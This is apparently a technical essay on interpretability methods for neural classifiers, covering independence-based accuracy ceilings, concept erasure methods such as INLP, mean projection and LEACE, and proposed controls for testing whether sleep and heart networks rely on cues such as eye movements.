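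*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports on a small Particle Transformer trained to recognize top jets. Top jets usually have three cores, but the network's internal values better encoded quantities suited to two cores than those suited to three. As with any probe, this doesn't show that these quantities affect the network's decision.

Budhraja and colleagues directly measured how a jet's width affects the network's output. They stretched or compressed each jet by about 5% while keeping the number, momentum, charge and type of its particles the same, so only its width changed. At the particle counts where the network was most sensitive, it rated 80 to 90% of jets as more likely to be gluon jets after stretching. This agrees with physicists' expectation that gluon jets are wider.

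A similar experiment could test whether a classifier uses color flow to identify W jets. A researcher could move faint radiation from around the cores into the region between them, adjust the image to keep mass and n-subjettiness the same, and record how the W score changes.

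## How much accuracy independence allows

By itself, the constrained sleep network's representation predicted REM sleep with 90.3% accuracy, while those of the constrained heart networks stayed between 52% and 58%. These scores should be compared with the highest accuracy that independence allows. Two accurate predictors of the same label must often agree, but independent predictors agree only by chance, so a representation that is independent of a good predictor cannot predict well by itself.

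### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose the two categories are equally common. Classifier A uses only the known features f, chooses each category half the time and errs with probability e. Let B be any prediction made from the representation g alone. If g is independent of f, then B is independent of A, and the two agree exactly half the time. Whenever B is right, either A is right too, so they agree, or A is wrong. Therefore

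P(B is right) ≤ P(A and B agree) + P(A is wrong) = 1/2 + e.

If the known features allow 94% accuracy, an independent representation can reach at most 56%.

This ceiling is a special case of a result about fairness. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) considers predictions that must be independent of membership in one of two groups, such as men and women. Theorem 3.1 states that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their shares of positive labels. Each group's error rate is at least the gap between its share of positive labels and its share of positive predictions. Independence makes the share of positive predictions the same in both groups, so it cannot equal both shares of positive labels when those differ.

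The theorem applies here if the two groups are the recordings that A calls positive and those it calls negative. When A's mistakes are split evenly between the categories, the shares of positive labels in these groups are 1 − e and e, so B's error rates in the two groups sum to at least 1 − 2e. The groups are equally large, so B's overall error is at least 1/2 − e, which gives the same ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling is higher if A makes more mistakes in one category, and it reaches (1 + 6e)/(2 + 4e) when all the mistakes are in one category.

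A representation at the ceiling can supply everything the known features miss, even if its accuracy by itself is low. Zhao and colleagues calculate the most information about a label that a representation can keep while remaining independent of another variable, assuming that the input determines both. For A's predictions, with mistakes split evenly, their Theorem 4.1 gives 2e bits out of the 1 bit in a balanced label, or 0.12 bits when e = 0.06. One representation that achieves this identifies the label with certainty in 12% of recordings and gives no information about the other 88%. Guessing on those gives an accuracy of 12 + 44 = 56%. But A is always right about the 88%, so f and g together determine every label.

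The representation may also keep nearly all the other information in the recording. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), perfectly removing a concept can leave at most the information that the concept does not determine. If an input has 1,024 equally likely values and the concept divides them in half, up to 9 of the 10 bits can remain. But if the concept predicts the label with 94% accuracy, no more than 0.12 bits of what remains can be about the label.

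### The heart scores are close to the ceiling

Beer and colleagues report how well a small network detected atrial fibrillation from each set of known features alone. The ceilings in this table are calculated from those accuracies, assuming balanced categories and exact independence, and do not appear in their paper. All values are percentages.

| Features removed | Accuracy from f alone | Ceiling if mistakes are split evenly | Ceiling if all mistakes are in one category | Accuracy from g alone |
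|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 93.9 | 56.1 | 60.9 | 57 |
| P-wave | 87.3 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 58 |
| Both | 95.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 52 |

The RR-constrained network's 57% is slightly above the lower ceiling, but not meaningfully. Beer and colleagues give a sample size of 620 for one of these tests, which implies a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The balance of the categories is also slightly uncertain, because balanced categories and 93.9% accuracy would give an F1 score of at least 0.93, and the reported score is 0.91.

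The fall from the baseline's 94% to between 52% and 58% is therefore roughly what independence requires. It does not rule out another useful feature in the recordings. If the RR features' mistakes are split evenly, even a feature that corrected all of them could score only 56.1% by itself while remaining independent of the RR features.

Beer and colleagues attribute the low scores of the two networks, each with one feature set removed, to the high correlation between the RR and P-wave features. Removing one set also removes information in the other. At least some of this correlation follows from the classifiers' accuracy. The RR classifier is right in 93.9% of recordings and the P-wave classifier in 87.3%, so on the same recordings both must be right at least 81.2% of the time. Balanced, independent classifiers would agree only 50% of the time. The two feature sets would therefore be correlated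 even if atrial fibrillation were the only thing connecting them.

The experiment also contains a positive control. The network constrained on the P-wave features was free to learn about RR intervals, which are known to be in the recording and highly informative. It also received the P-wave features at its final layer. If it had learned the remaining information well, its accuracy should have approached the 95.5% that the two feature sets reach together. It reached only 89.7%, less than the 93.9% from the RR features alone, so removing the P-wave features had largely hidden the RR cue.

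A penalty can also reduce accuracy more than independence requires. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict whether people had incomes above $50,000 while removing information about gender. Raising the penalty weight from 5 to 50 barely changed the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes (0.032 to 0.028), but it raised the sum of the two groups' error rates from 0.295 to 0.360. Accuracy below the maximum that independence allows may therefore be due to the training settings, even when the input contains more usable information.

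### Measuring what the representation adds

Comparing f alone with f and g together better measures new information, because g then needs to add only what f lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*. They give the example of a representation that identifies a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. This representation does worse than the word alone, since most words are unambiguous, but it supplies exactly the information the word lacks. To measure what the representation adds, they train one model on the word and the representation and another on the word with zeros in place of the representation, then subtract the second model's performance from the first's. Both models belong to the same family, so a difference in their form cannot create or hide a gain.

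The choice of comparison affected the results. With the word's own score subtracted, the second contextual layer of ELMo, an older language model, seemed to contain less information about part of speech than the first (0.16 bits compared with 0.20). When the models predicting part of speech also received the word, the figures were 0.20 and 0.22. About half of the second layer's apparent loss was therefore information the word already supplied.

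The published heart results allow a rough version of this comparison.

| Features | f alone | f and g together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 93.9% | 94.5% | +0.6 |
| P-wave | 87.3% | 89.7% | +2.4 |
| Both | 95.5% | 92.1% | −3.4 |

Only two of the three combined models did better than the known features alone, although Beer and colleagues describe the combined models as slightly better. The third did 3.4 points worse, even though adding g cannot reduce the information available. A likely reason is that the predictions from f alone came from a network with two hidden layers, while the combined model used a single linear layer.

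Chang and colleagues ran a particle experiment in which the two classes differed only in mass. A linear network that received the mass along with the raw measurements reached an AUC of 0.939, while a deep network reached 0.989. They warn that this gap could be mistaken for evidence of another useful quantity, when the linear network may just be unable to use the mass fully. The Z′ particles cluster around one mass, but a linear network can only favor masses above or below some threshold.

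The heart data show a similar effect. The baseline network had an accuracy of 89.8%, but a separate network trained on its representation reached 94%. Training a separate network on the same representation can therefore change accuracy by more than any of the three differences in the table. To measure what g adds, Beer and colleagues would need to train the same type of network on f with g and on f with zeros, using the same recordings.

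For now, the best evidence that known features are sufficient comes from networks trained without a penalty. Neither the baseline network nor the separate network trained on its representation exceeded the 95.5% accuracy achieved with the two sets of known features. This supports Beer and colleagues' view that their network learned little of value beyond those features, but it does not rule out a feature that their network failed to learn.

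### The sleep score is probably too high for independence

The sleep experiment has the opposite problem. The four frequency-band powers predicted REM with 69.5% accuracy on balanced categories, so e = 0.305 and the ceiling is 80.5% if the mistakes are split evenly between categories. The constrained representation reached 90.3%, which is well above this ceiling and also above the 87.9% that would be possible if all the mistakes were in one category.

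However, these ceilings are not directly comparable with the 90.3%. Beer and colleagues say they balanced the categories specifically for the test of the known features, so the test of g probably used the natural mix, in which 20.3% of segments were REM. With that mix, always answering "non-REM" would be right 79.7% of the time.

We can estimate a ceiling for this mix by assuming that the four band powers reduce to one score, which is normally distributed in each category with the same variance. An accuracy of 69.5% on balanced categories then means that the two categories' average scores are 1.02 standard deviations apart. If we divide the natural mix at its median score, REM would make up 32.4% of the upper half and 8.3% of the lower half. By Zhao and Gordon's theorem, the error rates in the two halves must add up to at least 24.1 percentage points. The overall error is the average of those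 two rates, so it must be at least 12%, which puts the ceiling at about 88%.

The reported score exceeds this too, but the estimate depends on the assumed distributions. Without those assumptions, the ceiling calculated from the classifier's answers alone would be 89.7% if it was wrong about 30.5% of REM segments and 30.5% of non-REM segments. The ceiling would be about 92% if most of its mistakes were missed REM segments, which the reported F1 score of 0.64 suggests, assuming REM was the positive category. The representation was therefore probably not independent of band power, but the published figures do not prove this.

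Another result points the same way. If f and g are independent, knowing g cannot make f less informative about the label Y. In terms of mutual information I,

I(f; Y | g) = I(f; Y, g) − I(f; g) ≥ I(f; Y),

because I(f; g) is zero. Band power should therefore have added at least as much information to the constrained representation as it provides by itself. But accuracy was 90.3% from g alone and 90.2% from f and g together. More information does not always improve accuracy, and the linear layer may have used f poorly, so this is only a further hint.

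The removal check could easily have missed the minimum dependence that these accuracies require. Suppose the 90.3% also held on balanced categories. Then a prediction that is right 90.3% of the time and one that is wrong 30.5% of the time must agree in at least 59.8% of cases, compared with 50% if they were independent. At that minimum, if both choose each category half the time, their correlation is only about 0.2, and one explains about 4% of the variation in the other. Beer and colleagues' R² of −0.037 is an average over four features from an imperfect predictor, so it cannot rule out a dependence this small.

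Beer and colleagues conclude that the EEG contains local features that predict REM and are independent of band power. If the ceiling applies, features that predict REM this well cannot be fully independent of band power. The dependence could come from leftover frequency content, but it could also arise without the network measuring band power. A very good detector of eye movements would be statistically related to band power, because eye movements and band power both change with sleep stage.

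### Independence given the label

Ordinary independence excludes too much because it rules out cues that are related only through the label, as well as cues that copy each other. Suppose two cues are each right 80% of the time in both categories, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. An independence penalty discourages the second cue even though it shares only the label with the first. Exact independence would limit g to 70% accuracy.

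With the settings of the heart experiment, the network could do better by discarding the second cue altogether. If f and g each consist of one of these cues, HSIC is proportional to the square of their correlation. The correlation is 0.36, so the penalty is about 13% of the penalty for an exact copy. For a batch of 32 with λ = 500, the penalty is about 53 for a copy and about 7 for the second cue. Adding the second cue to the first lowers the best possible cross-entropy from 0.500 to 0.374 per example, or by only about 4 for the batch. The real representation has 512 numbers and could allow the network to keep the cue with a smaller penalty, but the example shows that the penalty can remove a useful cue that is not a copy of anything.

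An alternative is to require independence only among examples with the same label:

P(f, g | Y) = P(f | Y) · P(g | Y).

In the sleep case, g could differ between REM and non-REM segments, but within each category it could not give any information about band power. The second cue in the example meets this condition without losing any accuracy. A copy of the first cue does not meet it, because the copy would still match the first cue perfectly within each category.

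In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) recommend this condition for a related problem. Suppose that most dogs in a set of training photographs have light fur and most cats have dark fur. A perfect classifier that ignores fur color will still give answers that correlate with it, because the true labels do. They prove, for linear relationships, that the best classifier here satisfies independence given the label but not ordinary independence. A penalty for ordinary dependence therefore lowers accuracy even when the classifier does not use the unwanted feature.

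The right independence condition depends on how the data arise. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that should not change when some property of the input changes. If the label is a cause of the input, such predictions must be independent of the property given the label. If the input is a cause of the label, ordinary independence may be appropriate. Using the wrong condition can discard more information than necessary.

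Atrial fibrillation causes both irregular intervals and missing P-waves, and REM sleep affects both eye movements and brain waves. This favors assuming that the signals are independent given the label. The choice is less clear for sleep, because a technician assigned the labels by looking at the recordings, so the signals also influenced the labels.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) shows that independence given the label is compatible with perfect prediction but can still limit accuracy. Suppose the removed feature and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and every combination of label and feature value can occur. Then a prediction that is independent of the feature given the label can do no better than the best prediction from the rest of the input alone. This limit suits a researcher looking for new cues, since any accuracy above it would have to come from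 the known feature.

Real cues are unlikely to be fully independent given the label. Noise in a heart recording may change the measured P-wave energy and make R-peaks harder to find, which would link the two feature sets even among recordings with the same diagnosis. The conditional penalty could then also remove some useful information, but it would no longer penalize the dependence that exists because both feature sets are related to the diagnosis.

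Researchers can apply the condition by calculating HSIC separately within each category. That would need larger batches than Beer and colleagues used, because a batch of 32 contains only about six or seven REM segments at the natural mix. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) offers another method, CIRCE, which constructs a quantity from the label and the unwanted feature and penalizes dependence on it. Ordinary independence from this quantity gives the required conditional independence.

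A narrower remedy preserves the representation's covariance with the label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a method that does this while preventing any linear classifier from recovering the unwanted concept. The method can help when the final layer stays fixed. But the paper also proves that if a linear final layer is retrained without regularization (a penalty on its weights), the predictions are the same as after any other projection that removes the same directions from the representation. Preserving the covariance does not restore the information in those directions.

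The particle physicists avoided the problem by reweighting their data so that the known feature no longer predicted the label. Zhao and Gordon's bound then falls to zero and no longer limits accuracy. In the example with two cues, reweighting the data to make the first cue useless leaves the second with its full 80% accuracy. Chang and colleagues' final AUC of 0.494 is therefore much better evidence that nothing useful remained than the heart experiment's 52%. Beer and colleagues could similarly weight their sleep segments to match band power between REM and non-REM, though this would reduce their effective sample size.

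### What a missing peak can show

If the constrained network has no peak at the landmark, the suspected signal may be absent from the input. But the penalty may also have removed it. This risk is greatest for the most useful signals, because a signal that predicts the label well has to be related to any known feature that also predicts it well. The network may also have failed to learn the signal, or may respond to it at varying times, so that averaging flattens the response.

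Similarly, a large fall in accuracy after removal does not establish that the original network used the removed feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, started with classifiers that did not use a concept and removed it from their representations with a common method, which trains a second classifier to recognize the concept and deletes the direction that this classifier relies on. The second classifier also relied on features needed for the main task, so the deletion either lowered accuracy or made the main classifier start using the concept. When the concept and label were correlated strongly enough, the main classifier could end up guessing at random. HSIC does not involve a second classifier, but the accuracy ceiling leads to the same conclusion.

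A missing peak is more informative if the same procedure can detect a comparable signal that is known to be there. A researcher could add a small artificial waveform to the EEG at recorded times, in 80% of REM segments and 20% of non-REM segments, and train the constrained network again. The waveform would be about as useful as one of the 80% cues and would be related to band power mainly through the label. If the network had a clear peak at the waveform but none at the eye movements, the researcher could reasonably conclude that it did not respond to eye movements in a comparable way. If it had no peak at the waveform either, the missing peak at the eye movements would be almost no evidence about whether the EEG contains a useful trace of them.

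## What the test says about the original classifier

A residual peak is a property of the constrained network, but the question is often about the baseline, since people use classifiers produced by ordinary training. Drawing conclusions about the baseline from the constrained network's map assumes that the penalty uncovered a response the baseline already had. But penalizing one cue can also lead the network to learn another.

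This assumption can be false. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the new networks learned features that the original networks had not used. The jet experiments also suggest that the assumption can fail, because the network that de Oliveira and colleagues trained on reweighted jets classified those jets better than the networks trained without weights.

### Three explanations for a noisy baseline map

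The baseline sleep network's averaged map showed only noise around eye movements, while the constrained network's map had a distinct peak there. At least three explanations fit this result.

- **The baseline used eye movements, but other activity masked the response.** Rescaling makes this plausible. Suppose an eye movement raises the map by 1. If the map ranges over 20 units in that segment, the rescaled rise is 0.05. If removing band power shrinks the range to 4 units, the same rise becomes 0.25.
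- **The baseline did not use eye movements.** It classified well enough without them, and the constrained network learned to use them only because the penalty discouraged it from representing band power.
- **The baseline used eye movements, but the response appeared elsewhere in the map.** The network's wide receptive field allows this. If the distance between the movement and the response varies, averaging flattens the response.

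The explanations predict different results from tests on the baseline itself.

| Explanation | REM score after replacing the eye movements in the EEG | Baseline map after erasing band power from the finished network | Where the baseline map changes after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked response | Falls | Peak at the eye movements | At the eye movements |
| No use | Stays the same | No peak | No consistent change |
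| Response elsewhere | Falls | No peak at the eye movements | At other positions |

The masking explanation is the easiest to check because averaging the baseline's maps without rescaling them requires no new training. With enough eye movements, a steady rise of 1 unit should become visible in the average.

### Erasing information from a finished network

A researcher can also remove information without retraining. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. They confirmed that a linear classifier could recover a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's representation. They then deleted that property from the representation, passed the result to BERT's unchanged output layer, and measured how well the model still predicted words. They rejected adversarial training because it would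 have changed the network they wanted to study.

The results distinguish the information BERT encodes from the information it uses. A linear classifier could identify the beginnings of phrases from BERT's representations with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse parts of speech (such as noun or verb) lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Accuracy before deletion is so high because the input in this version of the task includes the word BERT has to predict. Across six properties, how easily a property could be recovered had almost no relation to how much deleting it reduced accuracy.

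Elazar and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does hardly better than always choosing the most common category. For a representation h and a classifier with weights w, one deletion gives

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

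A two-number representation is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the representation is (z + u, u), where z is the property to delete, u is an unrelated signal, and each equals 1 or −1. The table compares INLP with two alternatives.

| z | u | Original | INLP, first round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
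| −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The first number minus the second equals z, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) predicts z perfectly. For the point (2, 1), h · w is 1 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the projection subtracts half of (1, −1) and gives (1.5, 1.5). The averages for the two values of z still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so some information about z remains. A second round removes it by deleting the only direction left, which turns every point into (0, 0) and removes u as well.

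Mean projection deletes the direction that joins the two averages, which here is the first number. It needs only one step, but it can remove too much. If the final layer uses the first number as its score, mean projection changes that score from z + u to a constant 0. A researcher might then attribute the whole loss to z, although removing u caused part of it.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the score to u, so only z disappears. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a category better than a constant guess exactly when every category has the same average representation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the category. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change:

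r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the property. In the example, LEACE moves each point by a squared distance of 1, compared with an average of 2 for mean projection.

The same calculation works for numerical features such as the four band powers, so LEACE would remove at most four directions from the sleep network's 512. Because the edit and the final layer are both linear, the baseline's activation map is, apart from a constant, exactly the sum of a map from the erased part and a map from the remaining part. A peak at the eye movements in the second map would support the masking explanation. But an equal dip in the first map at the same moment would cancel that peak, so the response to the eye movements would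 have no net effect on the score.

Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence, which HSIC measures. Nonlinear traces of band power could remain after linear erasure, so a peak would not rule out band power as its source.

### Controls for a removal

Accuracy can fall after a deletion even if the classifier didn't use the deleted property. Any large enough change to a representation can damage it, and deleting one property may also delete others correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore used two controls. In the information control, they deleted the same number of random directions, which should do less damage than deleting the property. In the selectivity control, they supplied the correct value of the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

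*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares the three methods on BERT. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent after deleting grammatical relations (41 categories), fine-grained parts of speech (45) or coarse parts of speech (12).

| Deletion | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
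|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Random deletions did more damage than INLP in two of the three cases, so INLP's large effects in those cases are not evidence that BERT used the property. Mean projection and LEACE had smaller effects but passed the control every time, because the same number of random deletions had almost no effect.

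The number of directions INLP deleted explains much of its failure. It deleted 779, 765 and 240, while the other two methods deleted 41, 45 and 12. BERT's representation has 768 numbers, so 779 random directions would normally cover all of it and leave the output layer with no information. INLP's own directions must have overlapped, since its accuracy was higher. The comparison therefore shows that INLP deleted too much for a fair control, not that grammatical relations are unimportant. In the original experiments, INLP deleted 738, 585 and 264 directions for the same properties and passed all three comparisons, though narrowly for grammatical relations (7.1% against 12.3%).

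The newer methods also did better on the selectivity control. With the correct labels restored, accuracy reached between 96.6% and 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE, compared with 87.1%, 92.2% and 96.6% after INLP. Setting up this control changed the output layer so much that every edited network scored below 6% before retraining. Most of the recovery therefore came from retraining the layer, and only the differences between the methods are informative.

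The information control could be adapted to Beer and colleagues' test. A researcher could shuffle the band powers among the segments, penalize dependence on the shuffled values, and still give the final layer the real ones. The penalty would then disturb training without removing information about band power. If this network also had a peak at eye movements, removing band-power information would not explain the peak.

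### Cues whose influence spreads

Evidence from image classifiers supports the third explanation, a response elsewhere in the map. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested how long a cue's influence stays at the positions where the cue entered the network. They used pairs of pictures that differ in a single cue. Each picture in the Waterbirds dataset shows a bird pasted onto a background, and 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The paired picture has the same bird in the same place on the opposite kind of background. In UrbanCars, the cues are the background and an object near the car, and each matches the type of car 95% of the time.

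They ran both pictures through the same network. At one layer, they took the values at the cue's positions from the cue-free run, inserted them into the original run, and let the later layers finish the calculation. They then computed

W = (z − z_swap) / (z − z_free),

where z is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, z_free is its score for the cue-free picture, and z_swap is its score after the swap. If the scores are 5, 3 and 4.8, W is 0.1, so the swap undid only a tenth of the cue's effect. They called a cue locked in if W was at most 0.20 at three successive layers among those they tested.

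With ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer), between 86.2% and 93.1% of pairs reached this state. It began, at the median, 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and network. The difference between the two runs usually spread outside the cue's positions before that, while the swap still worked. Two further datasets, with dogs in various environments and a broader range of objects, had lock-in rates of 83.8% to 88.9%.

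The controls make it unlikely that the pattern is a simple editing artifact. Neither swapping a background for another of the same kind nor swapping values at random positions reproduced it. Swapping a wider area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. When Wang and Lu made the cue-free pictures in two different ways, the depths at which 2,312 pictures locked in had a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two methods.

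This matters for class activation maps because they use the last convolutional layer, which is well beyond the median starting point. ResNet-50 ends with the same averaging and weighted sum as the sleep network, so at the last layer W equals the share of the cue's effect on the score that appears at the cue's own positions in the activation map. If W is 0.1 there, 90% of the effect appears elsewhere in the map. A network can depend heavily on a cue even if its map has little or no peak at the cue's location, and activity far from a landmark may still come from the landmark.

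Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5, about half of the suitable pairs, so their lock-in rates describe cues that matter to the score. The rates also come from pictures, and a network for EEG could behave differently. For the sleep network, a researcher could compare the maps of a segment with and without its eye movements and calculate how much of the total change lies within half a second of those movements.

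Wang and Lu also applied LEACE to the cue's positions. Afterward, a linear classifier could identify the cue from the network's final representation only 50.9% of the time, down from 92.4%. The network's predictions still differed from those for the cue-free pictures by 0.28 times the original difference. They interpret this as the cue still having an influence after it had become undetectable. But the final layer is linear, so if no linear classifier can detect the cue, the average scores must be nearly the same with either version of it. The remaining difference could be influence that varies from picture to picture, or damage from the erasure itself.

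### Compensation after a removal

If removing a feature leaves the score unchanged, the network may still have used that feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, may preserve the behavior, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally.

Even without retraining, removing a cue that a classifier uses can leave its output unchanged if another cue has the same effect. Suppose part of a network outputs the larger of two values, one from eye movements and one from band power, and both equal 1. Removing either cue leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Testing one cue at a time would suggest that neither matters. To detect this, a researcher needs to remove each cue separately and then both together.

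Wang and Lu provide some evidence from UrbanCars, where they trained a small additional network to fill in cue-free values at the positions of a cue. They report that accuracy on the worst-classified combination of car, background and object was 47.7% without correction, 68.1% after correcting for the background, 65.8% after correcting for the object, and 80.1% after correcting for both in turn. After they corrected for one cue, the other evidently still influenced the network.

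It is less clear whether its influence grew. After the correction for the background, their measure of remaining dependence on the object rose from 1.00 to 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. After the correction for the object, the measure for the background rose to 1.04. They take this as a sign that weakening one cue can increase the relative contribution of the other.

However, the measure only compares the corrected prediction with the prediction for a picture without the object. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 95% originally, 85% without the object, and 70% after the background correction. The measure is then about 1.13, even though nobody has tested how much the object matters once the background is corrected. A direct test would remove the object before and after that correction and compare the two changes in score.

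Retraining allows much more compensation, and the constrained sleep network had a whole training run in which to switch to other cues.

### Replacing the event in the input

The most direct way to find out whether the baseline uses eye movements is to change the EEG and leave the network alone. Wang and Lu's picture pairs are a useful model. For the sleep network, the procedure would be:

1. Use the EOG to find every eye movement in a REM segment.
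2. Replace the EEG around each one with a stretch of the same length from the same sleeper, scalp channels and sleep stage, in which the EOG shows no eye movement. The new stretch should have similar band power and join the surrounding signal smoothly.
3. Run the original and edited segments through the unchanged baseline network.
4. Calculate the change Δ = s(x) − s(x′), where x is the original segment, x′ is the edited one, and s is the REM score minus the non-REM score.

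Replacing all the eye movements in a segment is important because they often come in bursts. If a single eye movement is enough to raise the score, removing one of five may change nothing. The edited segments would still resemble real data, since specialists label some segments without eye movements as REM.

A comparison edit would measure the effect of splicing. The researcher would replace each eye movement with another from the same sleeper, as Wang and Lu swapped one background for another of the same kind. Suppose the average score difference is 2.00 for the original segments, 1.95 after this comparison edit, and 1.70 after inserting stretches without eye movements. Splicing then accounts for 0.05 of the fall, and the loss of the eye movements accounts for the other 0.25. The fall from 1.95 to 1.70 lowers the probability of REM from about 87.5% to 84.5%.

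The average has to include every replaced segment. Wang and Lu could discard pairs in which the cue had little effect because they were studying how the influence of an important cue spreads. Discarding such segments here would guarantee a positive result. As with the activation maps, the researcher should also average within each sleeper before averaging across sleepers.

Running the same edited segments through the constrained network would connect the result to the residual peak. The band powers supplied to that network's final layer should keep their original values, so that any change comes from the representation. If the replacement lowered the REM score in both networks, the baseline was already using something in the replaced EEG. If it lowered the score only in the constrained network, the simplest explanation would be that retraining created the reliance.

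## Other causes of a peak in the right place

Replacing the EEG around an eye movement removes everything in the recording at that moment. If the REM score falls, the network was using something in that stretch, which could be a burst of an ordinary brain rhythm, another event in the brain, or the voltage of the eye. A residual peak is ambiguous in the same way, even when it is clearly taller than the peaks at random times.

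### Short bursts in the removed frequency bands

Beer and colleagues removed the share of power in each frequency band, measured over the whole 30-second segment. A one-second burst barely affects these shares, so a network could respond strongly to such bursts while its representation carries very little information about the four shares that the penalty covers.

The constrained network's continued response to sleep spindles fits this explanation. Beer and colleagues attribute it to the spindles' local shape, which whole-segment features miss. But a spindle is also a short burst of power in a narrow range of frequencies, so a network that tracked power from second to second would respond to it even if the network were insensitive to shape. Some whole-segment band power may also have remained, since the published accuracies suggest that independence was not exact.

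A researcher could test whether short-term power explains the peak by matching each eye movement with a moment in the same sleeper's REM sleep that has no eye movement but has nearly the same power in every band during the surrounding second. If the averaged map is just as high at the matched moments, short-term power is a sufficient explanation.

A second control shuffles the phases of the sine waves that make up the EEG. A wave's phase is its position in its cycle at the start of the recording segment. Shuffling the phases changes the waveform's shape but not its power in each frequency band. The researcher does this to the one second of EEG around each eye movement, smooths the joins, and runs the constrained network again. If the peak remains, the network can produce it from the power in each band alone.

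Adding one-second band powers to the known features and retraining would be less informative. Four bands over 30 seconds give 120 features, which is too many for a reliable HSIC estimate from a batch of 32. The penalty would also tend to remove the eye-movement trace, because that trace also has power in some of those bands.

### Brain activity that accompanies eye movements

Recordings from inside the brain show that other brain activity accompanies eye movements in sleep. *Single-neuron activity and eye movements during human REM sleep and awake vision* describes recordings of 600 single neurons or small clusters in 19 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. According to a review, *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade*, neurons in the medial temporal lobe fired less before an eye movement and more just after it. The start of a movement also coincided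 with voltage changes resembling ponto-geniculo-occipital waves, which travel from the brainstem to the visual cortex. A voltage change deep in the brain may be too faint to detect on the scalp, but these results make a companion event plausible.

Sawtooth waves are a more obvious candidate because they appear in ordinary scalp recordings. Filchenko, Bernasconi and colleagues, in *REM-sleep saw-tooth waves*, call them a hallmark of REM sleep. The team found the waves over the front and center of the head in 60 volunteers, and the electrodes in the sleep experiment were at the center. A network that recognized the waves could identify REM sleep without any information about the eyes. Its map could still have a peak near the eye movements, because sawtooth waves often come shortly before a burst of them.

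Aligning the maps first on the eye movements and then on the sawtooth waves would help to distinguish responses to the two events. Suppose the network responds to a sawtooth wave for 0.2 seconds, and the wave precedes the eye movement by anything from 0 to 1 second. The response keeps its full height in maps aligned on the sawtooth waves, but in maps aligned on the eye movements it spreads over about a second and falls to roughly a fifth of that height.

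Cases where eye movements and sawtooth waves occur separately are even more useful. If the peak appears at eye movements with no sawtooth wave nearby, sawtooth waves cannot be its only cause. If it appears only when both are present, or equally at sawtooth waves without eye movements, sawtooth waves become the better explanation.

Brain activity also changes over whole bursts of eye movements. Sleep researchers call the parts of REM sleep with such bursts phasic and the other 90% or so tonic. As its title indicates, *EEG desynchronization during phasic REM sleep suppresses interictal epileptic activity in humans* links phasic REM sleep to a desynchronized EEG, in which brain cells act less in unison. A network could respond to this change throughout a burst.

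That study's sampling method suggests a control. For each burst longer than 5 seconds, the researchers took a tonic stretch of the same length from the same REM period, starting 5 to 10 seconds after the burst ended. Comparing the network's maps for such pairs would measure the effect of the burst as a whole. Comparing moments with and without a movement inside the same burst would show whether individual movements matter.

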